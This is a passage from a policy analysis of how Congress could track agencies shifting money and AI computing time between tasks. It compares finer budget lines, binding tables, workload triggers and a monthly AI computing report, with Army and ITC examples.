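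4. Ask whether workload moved when money did not. Put the workload tables from successive justifications next to the money for the same lines. If spending is steady and completed work falls sharply, the agency has become slower, its cases have become harder, or some of its effort has gone elsewhere. The figures alone can't show which.

The International Trade Commission's import injury line, described earlier, is a good test of the fourth step. The table divides the money for the line by the number of new cases.

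| Fiscal year | Money for the line | New cases | Money per new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 actual | $46.1 million | 91 | $507,000 |
| 2026 estimate | $44.8 million | 87 | $515,000 |
| 2027 request | $42.8 million | 70 | $611,000 |

Money per new case would rise by 21 percent in two years. This could mean that the Commission plans to use some of the money for other work, but it is at least as likely that staff in 2027 would still be working on cases that companies filed in earlier years. A committee could ask about the increase, and data on hours per case would probably show which explanation is right.

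The procedure works worst when the records appear unchanged. If cheaper computing let an agency finish its old work and take on a new task at the same total cost, none of the four comparisons would show a change.

### Four possible changes to the rules

Congress already uses detailed lines, binding tables and staffing triggers in some places, so extending them would widen an existing practice. The workload trigger and the computing report below are inferred from gaps in those rules. All four can be tested on the earlier hypothetical $800 million account, with its eight $100 million lines and the Homeland Security thresholds.

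Congress could split each $100 million line into five $20 million lines, with separate lines for new claims and old overpayments. The agency could then add only $2 million to the overpayments line without notice, so a larger shift that now stays inside one line would become visible.

Splitting the lines could let the agency move more money in total without notice, because it could make many more moves, though each would be smaller. With eight lines, it could move at most $25 million across the whole account. With 40 lines, 20 could gain $2 million each while the other 20 lost just under $2 million each, for a total of almost $40 million. To prevent this, Congress would need to add a limit on the combined total. This is also an inference, and the current rule has no such limit.

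Finer budget lines would also depend on how the agency divided shared costs. If one AI contract served both kinds of claims, the agency would have to decide how much to charge to each line. It could keep last year's percentages even if its use of the systems for each kind of claim had changed considerably.

A funding table written into law would show the same movements of money as a nonbinding table, but agencies would be legally required to follow it. That would give them less flexibility. An agency that underestimated one line's electricity bill by $200,000 might need legal authority to cover the shortfall from another line. The table would still not show changes within a line.

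The Homeland Security staffing trigger for notices misses slow cuts because its baseline resets each year. If Congress kept the same baseline for three years, two annual cuts of just under 10 percent would total about 19 percent, and the agency would have to give notice in the second year.

A workload trigger would require a notice when the amount of work on a listed task changed by, say, 10 percent. It would catch the claims systems when they began to spend half their time on overpayments, but only if new claims fell or the rule measured work by time spent. Much of an agency's workload depends on outside demand, so the Trade Commission would have to send a notice for 2027 just because companies were expected to file about 20 percent fewer injury cases. Measuring each task's share of the agency's total effort would avoid only some of these false alarms.

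The agency would also have to define the tasks. If it listed a single task called "claims integrity", that could cover both checking new claims and pursuing old overpayments, and a shift of effort between them would never meet the trigger.

An agency could publish a monthly table with one row for each task its AI systems perform. Each row would give the number of cases the systems handled, the number a person reviewed, the task's share of all computing, and the date of any change to the systems' main instructions. The figures would have to cover the whole month, not just its last day.

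This monthly table is the only one of the four that would measure redirected machine time directly. Most of the work would be setting up the categories and making contractors hand over their records, since many agencies run AI on company-owned computers. Producing the table each month should take fairly little work if the systems already log their activity. Some details would have to stay secret, such as the rules for choosing which tax returns to audit, but a total for "choosing returns" would reveal little about them.

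The table needs case counts as well as computing shares, because shares alone can mislead. If the agency moved new claims to a more efficient model, their share of computing would fall even though the systems checked just as many. A more serious problem is that the AI systems might label their own tasks, and any wrong labels would make the published total wrong.

An inspector general could check the labels by reading the files behind a random sample of log entries. If one entry in ten were mislabeled, a sample of 50 would contain no mislabeled entries only about once in 200 tries. Reading 50 files is a small job for an audit office, but the check works only if the logs are complete and the auditors can open the files.

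The next table applies the four rules to some changes that the agency might make.

| Change | Finer lines | Binding tables | Workload notice | Computing report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves $10 million from new claims to overpayments | Yes, if each has its own line | Yes, if each has its own line | Only if the work changes enough | Yes, if AI work shifts with the money |
| Gives half the machine time to overpayments under a fixed-price contract | Only if the agency recalculates shared costs | Only if the agency recalculates shared costs | Yes, if new claims fall or the rule counts time | Yes |
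| Uses cheaper computing to add a task while finishing all the old work | No | No | Only if the rule counts time or new tasks | Yes |
| Labels the new task as the old one | No | No | Probably not | Only if someone audits the logs |

### The case for leaving agencies room to move

Each of these rules would take up somebody's time, and agencies often have good reasons to change their plans. Riccard and Fiorentino mention wars, natural disasters and recessions, which can upset a plan drafted more than a year earlier. They also quote GAO's view that reprogramming "is implicit in an agency's responsibility to manage its funds".

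A notice can be slow to produce because it may need approval from the head of a bureau, the department's secretary and OMB before it reaches the committees. Riccard and Fiorentino list the burden these notices place on Congress as an issue for lawmakers to consider.

The Air Force made 128 below-threshold moves in its research budget in one quarter of fiscal year 2018. If each had needed a notice, that budget alone would have produced more notices in three months than the number of reprogrammings the entire Pentagon publishes in an average year. Important notices would be easy to overlook among so many.

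In its fiscal year 2026 budget, the Army asked for a change in the other direction. Its "agile funding" proposal sought to raise the $15 million threshold to $50 million for procurement and $25 million for research and development, Federal News Network reported. The higher amounts would mainly have helped large programs. If Congress had kept the separate 20 percent limit, nothing would have changed for procurement lines under $75 million, because 20 percent of such a line is less than $15 million. On a $1 billion line, the Army could have added $50 million without approval, up from $15 million.

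The appropriators refused, arguing that the Pentagon had not fully used the flexibility it already had and that its own procedures caused many of its delays. They saw no new quantitative analysis to support the change. They also warned that moving money during the year without enough oversight creates uncertainty for programs and their suppliers, and they discouraged the Pentagon from asking again.

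The committees' point about evidence is fair. A higher threshold helps only if programs are held up waiting for approval, and the Army could have tested that by listing the moves it had delayed or abandoned. It is harder to judge from the committees' statement how much they added to the delay themselves, because they had an obvious interest in blaming the Pentagon's paperwork.

Yet the same appropriators approved all 13 of the Army's line mergers, which can have much the same effect as a higher threshold. Suppose the Army has two procurement lines of $60 million each. It needs approval to move more than $12 million from one to the other, but if the lines are merged, it can divide the $120 million between the two purposes however it likes.

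The two requests could reasonably be treated differently, because the committees could review each merger and decide whether they still needed to see the two purposes separately, while a higher threshold would have applied to every program at once. But after a merger, both the committees and outsiders lose that detail until someone splits the line again.

Rules about effort would be even more burdensome. An agency may give its AI systems new instructions several times a day, and a 30-day wait before each change would defeat much of the purpose of using them. After a hurricane, few people would want a disaster agency to give a month's notice before its systems started on the new claims. A monthly report after the fact would avoid that delay. Congress could reserve advance notice for changes it might want to block, such as using benefit records for immigration enforcement.
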